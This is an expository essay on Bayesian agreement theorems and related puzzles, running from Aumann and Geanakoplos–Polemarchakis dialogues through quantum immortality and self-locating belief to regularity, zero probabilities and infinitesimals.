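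Ruth has narrowed the card down to two possibilities and gives the claim probability 1/2. Tom has narrowed it down to three and gives the claim 1/3. Ruth knows Tom's credence because she knows the card is not the 4. Tom knows Ruth's because she would give the claim 1/2 whichever pair she was left with. But Tom thinks the card may be the 3. If it were, Ruth would think it might be the 4, and would not know whether Tom's credence was 1/3 or 1. So Tom does not know that Ruth knows his credence, and it is therefore not common knowledge.

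They will agree if they take turns stating their credences. Ruth says 1/2, as Tom expected. Tom says 1/3, which makes it common knowledge that the card is not the 4. Ruth says 1/2 again. She would have said 0 this time if the card had been the 3, so Tom rules out the 3 and moves to 1/2.

### Talking until they agree

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such exchanges always end in agreement if the two people share a prior and have finitely many cells. Whenever a stated credence could be news to the hearer, it splits at least one of the hearer's cells. Cells can't keep splitting forever, so eventually neither person could say anything that would be news to the other. Their credences are then common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem applies. Liang (2022) states in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* that the number of steps is always smaller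 than the total number of cells in the two partitions.

Both people may repeat their probabilities before they agree. In an example of Liang's, somebody picks a number from 1 to 9 at random. Bob learns whether it is from 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9. Carly learns whether it is from 1 to 4, from 5 to 8, or 9. The number is 1, and each states the probability that it is 3 or 4. Bob says 1/3 and Carly says 1/2. Neither learns anything new from the other's answer, so both say the same again. But if the number had been 4, Bob would have worked that out from Carly's 1/2 and changed his probability to 1. Because he repeats 1/3, Carly can rule out 4, and she changes her probability to 1/3 as well.

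Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that, for any number n, there is a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting credences for n − 1 steps and agree at the nth. The repetitions eventually lead them to agree, even though an onlooker would think that neither was listening.

Real conversations may never produce common knowledge. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) considers people who are unsure exactly when a message arrives. They never attain common knowledge as Aumann defined it, but the paper uses a revised definition to recover the result that they end up agreeing.

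Liang describes a case in which falling slightly short of common knowledge greatly changes how people act. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's "email game", two players want to coordinate on a risky action, but only in certain circumstances. Their computers automatically confirm each message, including confirmations, until one gets lost. In the game's equilibrium, both players choose the safe action no matter how many messages get through.

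Credences are less sensitive to small errors in common knowledge. In *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) define an approximate version of common knowledge. Roughly, a claim meets the definition if it is true in almost every case where some event occurs, and each person can almost tell whether that event has occurred. They prove that if two people have this knowledge of each other's credences, the size of the errors the definition allows limits how far the credences can differ. Their results also cover conversations over a noisy channel.

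### Two dice

People can agree without having combined their evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and consider the claim that both dice show the same number. Whatever number Alice rolled, she gives the claim probability 1/6, and so does Bob. Both knew in advance that they would, so their credences are common knowledge and they learn nothing by stating them. But if both rolled a 6 and told each other their numbers, they would become certain of the claim.

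Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare in the sense that, with probability 1, people reach in one step the credence they would have reached by sharing their evidence. The dice are an exception because they are perfectly fair. Suppose both are slightly loaded in the same way, so that the numbers 1 to 6 have probabilities of 16.4, 16.5, 16.6, 16.7, 16.8 and 17 per cent. If Alice rolls a 6, her credence that Bob's die matches hers is 17 per cent. When she tells him this, he can work out what she rolled and whether the dice match.

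This requires Alice to state her credence very precisely. If she rounded it to the nearest whole per cent, her 17 would leave Bob with five numbers she might have rolled. People also make dice, coins and packs of cards as fair as they can, so exact ties are more common in practice than one might expect from the theorem.

The problem with the dice is that each person's evidence is useless alone, though the two pieces together settle the question. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives a similar example, in which two people immediately agree on 0.5. But it also proves that in a large class of cases, agreement approximately combines what people know. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) describes an earlier theorem that guarantees this when the two people's information is substitutes, which roughly means that each person's information is less useful to somebody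 who already has the other's. The paper proves a similar result from a weaker condition.

### How long the conversation takes

People who know a great deal may have very many cells, so the bound that Liang gives could allow an absurdly long conversation. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find that this was why honest and rational people can go on disagreeing. He found instead that a shared prior allows two people to agree approximately after a number of messages that does not depend on how much they know. If they take turns to state their credences, they will be within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after at most

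1/(δε²)

messages. For example, 64 messages are enough for them to have at least a 75 per cent chance of being within 0.25 of each other. If they want a 90 per cent chance of being within 0.1, they may need 1,000.

The proof uses the fact that after one person states a credence, they should expect the other person's new credence to equal theirs on average. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks the chance is 90 per cent. Bob's new credence may be 85 or 95 per cent, depending on what else he knows, but Alice should expect it to average 90. Aaronson observes that human arguments don't work this way.

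Let a be the credence that Alice states and b Bob's credence after he hears it. For each value of a, the average of b is a, so

average of b² = average of a² + average of (b − a)²,

where each average is over all the outcomes, weighted by the shared prior. As long as there is a probability of at least δ that a and b differ by more than ε, the last term is greater than δε². When Bob replies, the average square rises by at least as much again. It can never exceed 1, because no credence does, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

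Aaronson also shows that the messages can be very short. Each person need only say whether their credence is well above, well below or close to that of an onlooker who has heard only the conversation, and the bound still holds up to a constant factor. The result extends to larger groups whose members talk only to their neighbours. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) later proved a bound of the same form, 3d/(ε²δ), for a more general kind of prediction, where d is the number of quantities being predicted.

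The probability of agreement in this theorem is calculated from the shared prior. Both people expect to agree, but if their prior is a poor guide to the world, they may still disagree after a long conversation. Aaronson suspects that to guarantee approximate agreement whatever the outcome, they would sometimes have to exchange an amount of information proportional to everything they know. The bound also concerns only agreement, not accuracy, and Alice and Bob satisfied it before they said anything about their dice.

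Working out each reply may also be too hard for real people. Aaronson describes a method that lets people with limited powers of calculation imitate perfect Bayesians so well that nobody could tell them apart by what they say. The time it takes does not depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for the modest goal that required 64 messages, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is 262,144, and Aaronson concedes that the method is not practical.

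### Any conversation could be rational

Two rational people must end up agreeing, but they can state almost any credences before they do. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite list of credences could have been stated in turn by two people who share a prior and conditionalize perfectly, as long as the list satisfies *certainty acquiescence*. This means that once one person says 0 or 1, the other must immediately agree, and neither may change their mind afterwards.

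Suppose that Alice and Bob, speaking in turn, both say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4. They seem to agree for four turns and then change their minds together for no reason. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a case in which this is rational. With their numbers multiplied by 12, it becomes a box of 176 equally likely tickets, some winning and some losing. Each ticket belongs to one row and one column of this table:

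| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 win, 3 lose | none | 24 lose | none | none |
| Row 2 | none | 3 win | 9 lose | none | none |
| Row 3 | 24 lose | 8 win | none | none | none |
| Row 4 | none | none | 12 win | none | 36 lose |
| Row 5 | none | 33 lose | 3 lose | 12 win | none |

Somebody draws a ticket from row 1 and column 1. Alice learns only its row and Bob only its column, and they discuss whether it wins.

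Alice speaks first and says 1/4. A quarter of the tickets in every row win, so Bob learns nothing about which row she saw. A quarter of the tickets in Bob's column win too, so he also says 1/4. He would have said 1 if he had seen column 4 and 0 if he had seen column 5, so Alice can now rule out both columns.

Without those columns, a quarter of the tickets in row 1 still win, so Alice repeats her 1/4. All the tickets left in row 4 win and all those left in row 5 lose, so she would have said 1 or 0 if she had seen either row, and Bob rules them both out. A quarter of the tickets left in column 1 win, so he repeats his 1/4. But column 2 now contains only winning tickets and column 3 only losing ones, so Alice can tell that he has seen column 1.

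She now knows that the ticket is one of the 12 in the top left corner. Nine of those win, so she says 3/4. She would have said 0 if she had seen row 3, so Bob now also knows that the ticket is in the corner, and he agrees with her.

Such a table can be built backwards from the end of the conversation. The 12 tickets in the corner are enough for a conversation in which both people say 3/4. Adding 24 losing tickets to Bob's column, in a row of their own, makes Bob say 1/4 first, because 9 of the column's 36 tickets now win. Adding a column of winning tickets and a column of losing ones, with enough of each to bring the winning share of every row to a quarter, makes Alice say 1/4 before that. These steps can be repeated to add any number of turns. The listener learns nothing from each new statement, but the reply shows that the ticket is not one of those just added.

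The same method works for any credence strictly between 0 and 1, because adding winning and losing tickets can produce any such share of winning tickets. A person may therefore rationally go from 99.9999 per cent confidence in a claim to 99.9999 per cent confidence in its negation. However, no rational person in these conversations can take back a 0 or a 1. A person says 1 only if every ticket they still consider possible wins, and a hearer who knows this must agree.

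One person's credence may also stay the same throughout while the other's changes in any way short of certainty. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis compare this to a lesson from an expert who has nothing to learn from the pupil. They suggest that Plato may have understood something similar, because in some of his dialogues the person talking to Socrates at first moves further from the right answer.

The theorem makes it hard to prove anybody irrational from a transcript alone, but it does not make strange conversations likely. Even with this carefully designed box of tickets, Alice and Bob would have the conversation described above only about 7 per cent of the time. An observer who knows what the two people could have learned can rule out many conversations. For example, when Alice and Bob had each tossed the coin once, and both knew this, Bob could not rationally have answered her 2/3 with 1/3.

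### People who share a prior and still disagree

Lederman shows how much Aumann's theorem depends on its other assumptions being common knowledge. In his examples, two people do in fact share a prior and reason correctly, and their credences are common knowledge, yet they disagree.

In one example, two people called Evens and Odds start by giving each number from 1 to 6 probability 1/6. Evens learns whether the number is 1 or 2, 3 or 4, or 5 or 6, and so always gives an even number probability 1/2. Odds learns only whether the number is above 3. The number is 1, so Odds learns that it is not above 3 and gives an even number probability 1/3.

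If the number had been above 3, someone with this prior would have said 2/3. But Lederman supposes that Odds would then have had a different prior, in which 5 was four times as probable as each of the other numbers, and so would still have said 1/3. So it is common knowledge that Odds says 1/3 and Evens says 1/2. Odds knows that they share a prior, but thinks the number may be 3. In that case Evens would think it might be 4, and would not know that they share a prior. In another example, it is common knowledge that two people share a prior, but not which prior it is, and their probabilities settle at 2/3 and 1/2.

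People may also be unsure whether the other conditionalizes. Arnheim and Diotima both begin by giving each number from 1 to 6 the same probability, and they consider the claim that the number is 1 or 6. Arnheim learns whether the number is above 3, and gives the claim probability 1/3 in either case. Diotima learns whether it is above 2. The number is 1, so she correctly gives the claim 1/2. If it had been above 2, she should have said 1/4 but would have mistakenly said 1/2. Arnheim knows only that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so he can't tell from her answer whether it is above 2. The possibility of a mistake is enough to keep him from learning what she knows, even though neither of them has made one.

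Lederman accepts that these examples feel artificial. People who are unsure of somebody's prior usually think it could have any of a range of values. But the examples only have to show that the theorem fails without the extra assumptions, and they do.

A third difficulty arises when people's evidence does not divide the possibilities into separate cells. Clarisse sees a rectangle from a distance and cannot distinguish lengths that differ by less than 0.6 centimetres. There are six possible rectangles, four with extreme dimensions and two in between. Whichever she sees, half of those she cannot rule out are extreme, so she always gives probability 1/2 to the rectangle being extreme. Somebody who has seen nothing gives it 2/3. Aumann's proof fails here because the sets of rectangles that Clarisse may be left with overlap, and adding them up counts the two middle rectangles too often. The example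 requires that Clarisse does not always know what she knows. If she could tell exactly which rectangles she had ruled out, she could often work out which one she was looking at. Lederman also gives a version in which she does know what she knows, but the other person is not sure that she does.

### Disagreeing with someone who may be mistaken

Lederman's most natural examples involve people who think others may have false beliefs. Collins gives one with three possibilities. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in any of three rooms, and is actually in the first. Alice has no further evidence and gives the first room 1/3. Bob has ruled out the third room and gives the first 1/2. Alice knows this, but she thinks he would have ruled out the third room even if the parcel had been there. Bob is right that the parcel isn't in the third room, and each knows the other's credences and opinions,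 but Alice has no reason to adopt his credence.

Collins proves that Aumann's theorem still holds for beliefs that may be false, provided the shared prior gives probability zero to every outcome in which either person would be mistaken. He thinks this condition makes the theorem useless. A person may be unable to coherently believe that one of their own current beliefs is false, but has no reason to give probability zero to other people's mistakes. Tom made a similar error when he ruled out every outcome in which his newspaper printed the wrong number.

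One could reply that Bob should describe his evidence more cautiously. He learns only that the third room looked empty, which could be true even if the parcel was there. If he conditionalized on that, he would leave the third room some probability, and he and Alice could agree after all. Collins objects that it is notoriously difficult to get from how things look to how they are. That is a fair objection to expecting people to reason this way. But a person who includes possible errors among the outcomes from the start, as in the examples of unreliable witnesses, does not have to begin with appearances alone.

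### Why people go on disagreeing

When scientists or jurors know one another's opinions and still disagree, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail, but the disagreement alone does not show which. The economist Stephen Morris presented public disagreement as perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors. Aaronson showed that long conversations are not the main obstacle to agreement, and he also turned to the question of where differences in priors come from. Lederman's examples suggest that even with the same prior, two jurors may disagree because each suspects the other has misremembered the evidence, or because neither is sure what the other considers a reasonable starting point.

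Aumann acknowledged that some people respect each other's opinions and still disagree heartily. He thought this could happen even with common priors, because such people might suspect each other of systematic errors, such as those Tversky and Kahneman had documented. Tversky also suggested to him that people may disregard information they find unpleasant. Aaronson mentions a survey in which 94 per cent of professors considered themselves better than their average colleague. People who think this are likely to give too little weight to what others say, whatever their priors.

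The scientists and jurors may also lack common knowledge of one another's opinions. Lederman finds this explanation promising but does not rely on it. People often exaggerate their confidence or keep doubts to themselves, and even sincere people seldom state their credences as numbers.

Knowing two jurors' credences is not enough to explain why they disagree. Even if they have told each other everything they noticed during the trial, they have little reason to suspect that their priors differed until they have checked each other's reasoning for mistakes.

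## The survivor and the bystander of a random experiment

Jurors who disagree can tell one another what they noticed. In a thought experiment about quantum theory, two people see the same event and hide nothing from each other, yet there is an argument that they should still disagree widely.

A random quantum event has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing Bob. He survives, and Alice sees him survive. Beforehand, both knew the odds and gave a probability of 1/2 to each of two accounts of quantum events. On a *collapse* account, such as the Copenhagen interpretation, only one of the possible results happens. On the *many-worlds interpretation*, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, all of them happen, each in its own *branch* of the universe, so Bob dies in one branch and lives in another.

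According to the argument, Bob was certain to find himself alive if many-worlds is true, because there would be a living Bob and a dead one could not observe anything. Alice could have seen him alive or dead, and her chance of seeing him alive was 1 in 10,000 under both accounts.

| | Probability under many-worlds | Probability under collapse | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for many-worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
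| Bob: "I survived" | 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99.99% |
| Alice: "Bob survived" | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 50% |

Bob's testimony does not help Alice judge many-worlds, because she knew beforehand that he would be convinced of it if he lived, whether or not it was true. Tegmark (1997) accepted this consequence in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* and wrote that such a survivor could "never convince anyone else".

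The argument is about what a survivor should believe, and gives nobody a reason to take such a risk. On either account, Alice should expect to see Bob die. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009) calls the claim that many-worlds makes survival certain a fallacy, and the philosopher David Papineau has argued that such a theory does not make it sensible to risk death.

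### What Bob and Alice disagree about

Bob and Alice know each other's credences and began with the same credence in many-worlds, so they seem to violate Aumann's agreement theorem. Quantum theory does not explain this, since Leifer and Duarte (2022), in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, find that people cannot agree to disagree in quantum theory. The fact that Bob is usually dead and knows nothing does not explain it either, since Caie, in *Agreement Theorems for Self-Locating Belief*, points out that the proof still works if some people do not exist in every outcome.

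But the theorem requires a shared prior for Bob's fate as well as for the two accounts. Bob's likelihoods imply a prior of 0.5 that many-worlds is true and he survives, while Alice's imply 0.00005. They therefore never shared all the priors the theorem requires, just as Mr A and Mr C agreed about the drug but not about Mr N. Bob and Alice can both be using the right likelihood only if "I survived" and "Bob survived" are different evidence, so that Bob learned something Alice did not.

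### Evidence about who one is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines self-locating beliefs as beliefs about one's own position in the world, not about what the world is like. *Self-locating evidence* is evidence about who or where one is. In *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom adapts an example from John Perry and David Lewis. Two people with amnesia are lost in a library, one on each floor. From the books they have learned every fact about the world, including that two such people are lost there. One then finds a map marked "You are here" and learns that she is on the second floor, although she already knew everything about the library.

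Lewis represented this kind of knowledge with *centred worlds*. A centred world is a way the world could be, together with one person's position in it. *Does Science need Intersubjectivity?* (2022) explains that a person's credence in a world is the sum of their credences in its centred worlds. Ruling out some positions can therefore change what a person believes about the world as a whole.

*The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) suggests that if many-worlds is true, nearly all our beliefs, apart from those about fundamental physics, are self-locating beliefs about which branch we are on. It identifies the probability of a result with the *weight* of its branch, found by squaring the size of a number that quantum theory assigns to the branch. The branch on which Bob lives has a weight of 0.0001. Bob learns that he is on that branch when he finds himself alive, and Alice learns that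 she is on it when she sees him alive. Both should then give this evidence a probability of 0.0001 under many-worlds as well as under collapse, so neither should change their mind about which theory is true.

### "I survived" and "somebody survived"

Bob may reply that branch weights are irrelevant, because many-worlds guaranteed a survivor and collapse did not. *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (Papineau, 2004) answers that Bob has learned that he is the survivor, not just that somebody survived. That he is the survivor is no more probable under many-worlds than under collapse.

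Suppose Bob holds one ticket out of 10,000 in an ordinary lottery with the same odds, and doesn't know whether the organizers sold all the other tickets or none of them. Somebody was certain to win if they sold them all, but there was only one chance in 10,000 of a winner if they sold only his. Bob's own chance was one in 10,000 in either case, so when he wins, neither he nor Alice learns anything about how many tickets the organizers sold.

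Counting only the fact that somebody got a result would also make many-worlds far too easy to confirm. Suppose Alice tosses a harmless quantum coin 20 times. Under many-worlds, somebody was certain to see the sequence she sees, whereas under collapse the chance was about one in a million. She would become almost certain of many-worlds whatever the coin did, so she could have drawn the same conclusion without tossing it.

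*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* objects that the accident, unlike the lottery, has no losers, because nobody can say "I died" the way a lottery loser can say "I lost". If being the same person is only a matter of continuous memories and experiences, after the accident "I" can refer only to the survivor, and "I am the survivor" adds nothing to "there is a survivor". To resist this, Papineau seems to need Lewis's view that there were two Bobs all along, exactly alike until the accident, only one of whom was going to live. Many supporters of many-worlds dislike such hidden facts about identity.

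The paper adds that Papineau's argument and one of Roger White's are either both sound or both unsound. White argues that the existence of many universes would explain why some universe permits life, but not why this one does. Several supporters of many-worlds want to keep the explanation that White rejects.

These are real drawbacks, but they do not justify a disagreement between Bob and Alice. If "I" adds nothing, Bob's evidence is only that a survivor with his memories exists. Alice knows that too, because she is talking to him, so they should agree on whether that evidence is 10,000 times more probable under many-worlds.

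### Outcomes that leave nobody to update

Bob's other reason for using a likelihood of 1 is that he could never have observed his own death. This reasoning gives the wrong answer even in a case that doesn't involve quantum theory. Suppose he and Alice think it equally likely that he was in real danger, with one chance in 10,000 of surviving, or that it was a false alarm and he was sure to survive. When he survives, both should be 99.99 per cent sure that it was a false alarm. But if Bob leaves out every outcome in which he is dead, his survival has probability 1 either way, and he learns nothing from it.

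*Killer Collapse* (Sebens 2015) relies on the same point in physics. On one version of a collapse theory, collapses would act like natural disasters, destroying branches and everyone on them. Sebens treats our continued survival as evidence against this version, which would be a mistake if outcomes without survivors could be ignored.

If Bob counts the outcomes in which he dies, his survival has probability 0.0001 under both many-worlds and collapse. If he leaves them out, it has probability 1 under both, because only outcomes in which he survives remain. The likelihood ratio is 1 in both cases. He gets a ratio of 10,000 only if he leaves these outcomes out under many-worlds but counts them under collapse, which is inconsistent.

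Bob's mistake is plainer if he has to wait an hour to find out whether the event will kill him. During that hour there is a living Bob on each branch, and neither knows which branch he is on. Each should give himself one chance in 10,000 of surviving, and if he survives, he can conditionalize on that in the usual way. It would be strange if shortening the wait made his survival strong evidence for many-worlds. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* calls this objection powerful, but replies that in an ideal case there would be no wait, and that there may be no definite fact about when branches separate.

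### Leslie's two groups

The philosopher John Leslie held that two people must sometimes give different probabilities to the same claim even when they know the same things. Bostrom calls such probabilities *observer-relative chances*. In Leslie's example, somebody divides a hundred women at random into groups of 95 and 5, then tosses a coin to decide which to call the Heads group. An outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the Heads group is the larger, while each woman thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that her own group is. One of the women, Liz, is in the Heads group, so she and the outsider seem to disagree about the probability that it is the larger.

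Bostrom replies that Liz doesn't know that her group is the Heads group. She gives 95 per cent to the claim that her group is the larger one but, like the outsider, 50 per cent to the claim that the Heads group is. If somebody tells her that she is in the Heads group, she moves to 95 per cent on the second claim too. An outsider who had picked Liz at random from all hundred women would do the same on hearing this. If he had picked her from the larger group, he would move to 100 per cent, and so would Liz once she knew how he had picked her.

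This reply is convincing, and it removes Leslie's reason for thinking that people with the same evidence may have to disagree. But Bob knows that he is Bob, so the reply does not solve his problem.

### The bookie and the group

Bostrom does accept a different kind of observer-relative chance. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. It creates a group of ten people if the coin lands heads and a group of one if it lands tails. One other person, the bookie, exists however the coin lands. Everyone knows this setup and their own role in it.

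Bostrom applies the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, under which people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from some *reference class*, here everybody in that world. The chance of being the bookie is 1/11 after heads and 1/2 after tails, so the bookie should give heads a probability of 2/13. The chance of being in the group is 10/11 after heads and 1/2 after tails, so its members should give heads 20/31.

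They disagree about the coin because they have different evidence about who they are. So for Bostrom, rational disagreement still comes only from different evidence, if "I am the bookie" counts as evidence. He also finds that in a wide range of such cases, there is no bet that both sides would expect to gain from.

A conversation can remove this disagreement. Suppose the bookie talks to exactly one member of the group, picked at random if there are ten. She would have met someone after either heads or tails, so her probability for heads stays at 2/13. The person she meets learns that he was picked, which is one tenth as probable after heads as after tails, so his probability for heads drops from 20/31 to 2/13.

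This works only if both use the same reference class. If each counted only people in their own role, the bookie would give heads a probability of 1/2 and the person she meets would give it 1/11. *agreement on anthropics* treats this as a fault of the Self-Sampling Assumption, because people who share their evidence should agree even when some of it is about who they are.

### Neal's rule

Neal (2006) does not use reference classes in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. Under Neal's rule, a person conditionalizes on every detail they remember, but only in the form "somebody with exactly these memories exists". This leaves out indexical information, the kind people express with words such as "I" and "now".

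The details of a subject's memories affect how many subjects she should think there are. Suppose an experiment has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely at first. A subject tosses a coin three times and gets heads, tails, tails. If she used only the fact that some subject got this sequence, she would give a probability of 0.9 per cent to being the only subject and 6.9 per cent to there being 20. But she should use all her memories, and the chance that the experiment includes somebody with all of them is very nearly proportional to the number of subjects. The right figures are therefore about 0.5 and 9.5 per cent, whatever sequence she tossed.

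Neal tests rules by imagining *companion observers*, who share all of a person's information except for who they are. If companions who follow a rule reach different conclusions, something is wrong with the rule or with how they apply it. Under Neal's own rule they must agree, because they conditionalize on the same facts. This principle is stricter than Bostrom's, because being different people never justifies disagreeing about the world once they have shared everything else. If the bookie and the person she meets followed this principle, both would assign heads a probability of 1/2.

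Alice and Bob are companions once they have talked, so Neal's rule also requires them to agree, but it does not determine what they should agree on. If every branch counts as part of what exists, many-worlds guarantees that two people with Alice's and Bob's memories exist, and both should move to 99.99 per cent. If branch weights count as probabilities, both should stay at 50 per cent. Neal leaves the interpretation of quantum theory aside and mostly applies the rule to universes too small to contain two people with identical memories. The 20 harmless tosses are a good reason to treat branch weights as probabilities.

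Philosophers still dispute the rules for self-locating evidence. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking. Neal argues that she should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, while others say 1/2. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, gives a new argument against 1/2. *Against Self-Location* (2024) denies that any rule can rationally compel a person's purely self-locating credences.

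### A prior that treats people differently

Someone who still wants Bob and Alice to disagree can do so without contradiction. Caie shows that Aumann's theorem fails for centred worlds, even when the disagreement is about a plain fact. In Caie's example there are two possible worlds and two people, who share this prior:

| | Being the first person | Being the second person |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
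| World 2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

Each then learns who they are. The first person gives World 1 a probability of 1/4 and the second gives it 3/4. They will still disagree even if all of this is common knowledge.

The prior is peculiar because it makes a person in World 1 three times as likely to be the second person as the first. Caie proves that agreement returns if the prior treats every position within a world alike and two things are common knowledge. The first is what everyone knows, including everyone that any of them might have been. The second is that each of them knows what they themselves know.

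Bob and Alice's likelihoods are lopsided in a similar way. Under many-worlds, Bob gives the branch on which he lives a weight of 1 when he considers where he might find himself, while Alice gives it 0.0001 when she considers where she might find herself. A defender can say that they disagree only because they have different evidence, since Alice can never learn "I survived" about Bob. In that case, no amount of honest testimony could make them agree. But the defender would still have to explain why the same branch should count 10,000 times as much for Bob as for Alice.

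## A coin tossed infinitely many times

Most of the people in the earlier cases had a short list of outcomes, such as 52 cards or six numbers on a die, and could give each one a probability above zero. Now suppose that somebody tosses a fair coin forever. Each possible outcome is an infinite sequence of heads and tails, and exactly one such sequence will occur. Regularity, the requirement that every possible outcome get a probability above zero, is much harder to satisfy here.

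### What is wrong with zero

One argument against giving probability zero to anything possible is about learning. David Lewis gave two versions in 1980, and Easwaran (2014) sets out the premises of both in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*. One is that a probability of zero never rises, and the other is that nobody can conditionalize on something they gave probability zero. Both assume that people learn only by conditionalization, and that P(H|E) must be defined as P(H and E) divided by P(E). Some theories instead treat conditional probabilities as basic, so P(H|E) can exist even when P(E) is zero.

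On those theories a credence can rise from zero, but only on evidence that also had probability zero. Easwaran sees no harm in this. If people can receive such evidence, a credence of zero doesn't stop them from learning. If they can't, perhaps because it would take an infinitely precise measurement, they aren't being stubborn by continuing to disbelieve the claim. This seems right for a claim about an entire infinite sequence, but it doesn't justify Walter's zero for the ace of hearts, because witnesses could report that card in the ordinary way and he would ignore them.

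A second argument is about betting. If Walter gives the ace of hearts probability zero, his fair price for a promise to pay £1 if it comes up is £0. He should therefore be willing to make that promise for nothing, although he may lose £1 and cannot gain anything. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony argued in 1955 that rational credences never make such a bet look fair. Philosophers call this requirement *strict coherence*. It is stronger than ordinary coherence, which rules out only bets that are certain to lose. Caves and colleagues relied on strict coherence in their account of compatibility.

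The argument assumes that people must accept a bet priced at exactly their credence times the stake. Easwaran requires only that they sell above that price and buy below it. The ordinary Dutch book argument still works under this weaker requirement, because a person who would lose $5 for certain on two bets will still lose if each price moves a few cents in her favour. But the argument against zero fails, because Walter may refuse to sell the promise for exactly £0. He would still sell it for a penny, but so would anybody who gave the ace of hearts one chance in a million.

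A third argument concerns accuracy. The *logarithmic score* charges a person according to the probability p they gave to the outcome that occurred:

charge = −ln p.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened receives a penalty of −ln p. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 1/2, 6.9 for one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million. It grows without limit as p approaches zero and is infinite at p = 0. A single infinite penalty makes the forecaster's average penalty infinite from then on, however good the other forecasts are.

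This assumes that the logarithmic score is the right measure of inaccuracy. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a person's credences and the truth, is never more than 2 for one set of outcomes. Under either score, people expect to do best by stating their actual credences. When there are more than two outcomes, the logarithmic score has the further advantage of depending only on the probability given to the one that occurred. But the threat of an infinite penalty would not worry Walter, because he is certain that the ace of hearts will not come up.

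Finally, many people feel that anything possible must be more probable than a contradiction. A contradiction has probability zero, so anything possible should have a probability above zero. This assumes that whenever one thing is more probable than another, it must have a higher numerical probability.

### Why real numbers run out

Probabilities that are ordinary real numbers cannot satisfy regularity for infinitely many tosses. At most two outcomes can have a probability of 1/2 or more, and at most three can have 1/3 or more. In general, at most n outcomes can have a probability of 1/n or more, because the probabilities of n + 1 such outcomes would add up to more than 1.

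Every positive real number is at least 1/n for some positive integer n. One can therefore list all the outcomes of positive probability by writing down any with probability 1, then any others with probability at least 1/2, then any others with probability at least 1/3, and so on. Each step adds finitely many outcomes, so every outcome of positive probability eventually appears. Mathematicians call a set *countable* if all its members can go on such a list.

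Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that the infinite sequences of tosses are uncountable. Given any list of them, one can build a new sequence by reversing the first toss of the first sequence, the second toss of the second, and so on. The new sequence differs from the nth one on the list at toss n, so it is not on the list. Together with the count above, this result proves that anyone whose probabilities are real numbers gives some sequences probability zero, whatever they believe about the coin.

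For a fair coin, every infinite sequence of tosses has probability zero. The chance that the first n tosses match a given sequence is 1/2ⁿ, which eventually falls below any positive real number as n grows. The chance that the tosses match it forever is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, so the only real number it can be is zero. Whichever sequence occurs, then, everyone who was certain that the coin was fair gave it probability zero. The guarantee for the actual outcome required a positive prior, so it never applies here.

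Infinitely many outcomes can each have a positive probability. For example, the first head can come on toss 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. But these add up to 1, so the remaining possibility, that heads never comes up, has probability zero.

Standard probability theory accepts zeros like these. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) gives the usual explanation for a quantity that can take any value on a line. Each exact value has probability zero, but an interval of values can have a positive probability, given by the area under a curve called a *density*. This is consistent because the rule for adding probabilities covers only countable lists, and an interval contains more points than any such list. Easwaran gives the example of a dart thrown at a board that a vertical line divides in two. The dart's centre can land exactly on the line, but if equal areas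 of the board are equally likely to be hit, the line has a smaller probability than a strip around it one hundredth, one thousandth or one millionth as wide as the board.

These zeros do much less harm than Walter's. A person who watches the coin sees only a finite run of tosses, and every finite run had a positive probability, so she can conditionalize after each toss for as long as she likes. She would have to divide by zero only if somebody told her the complete sequence. Under the logarithmic score, she receives a penalty of 0.69 for each toss. Her total penalty grows without limit even though her probabilities are exactly right, so an infinite penalty for the whole sequence doesn't show that she made a mistake.

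### Numbers smaller than every fraction

In 1980, Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed saving regularity with *infinitesimals*, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. No real number is infinitesimal, but in the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson proved that extending the real numbers to include infinitesimals creates no contradiction.

The proof begins with every true statement about the real numbers expressible in a certain formal language. It then adds a new symbol, c, and the statements that c is above 0, below 1/2, below 1/3 and so on. Any finite selection of these statements is true of the real numbers if c is a small enough positive number. By the compactness theorem of logic, a whole list of such statements can be true together if every finite selection from it can. So there is a number system that obeys the usual rules of arithmetic and contains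 an infinitesimal, c. Its members are called the *hyperreal numbers*, and they include infinitely large numbers such as 1/c.

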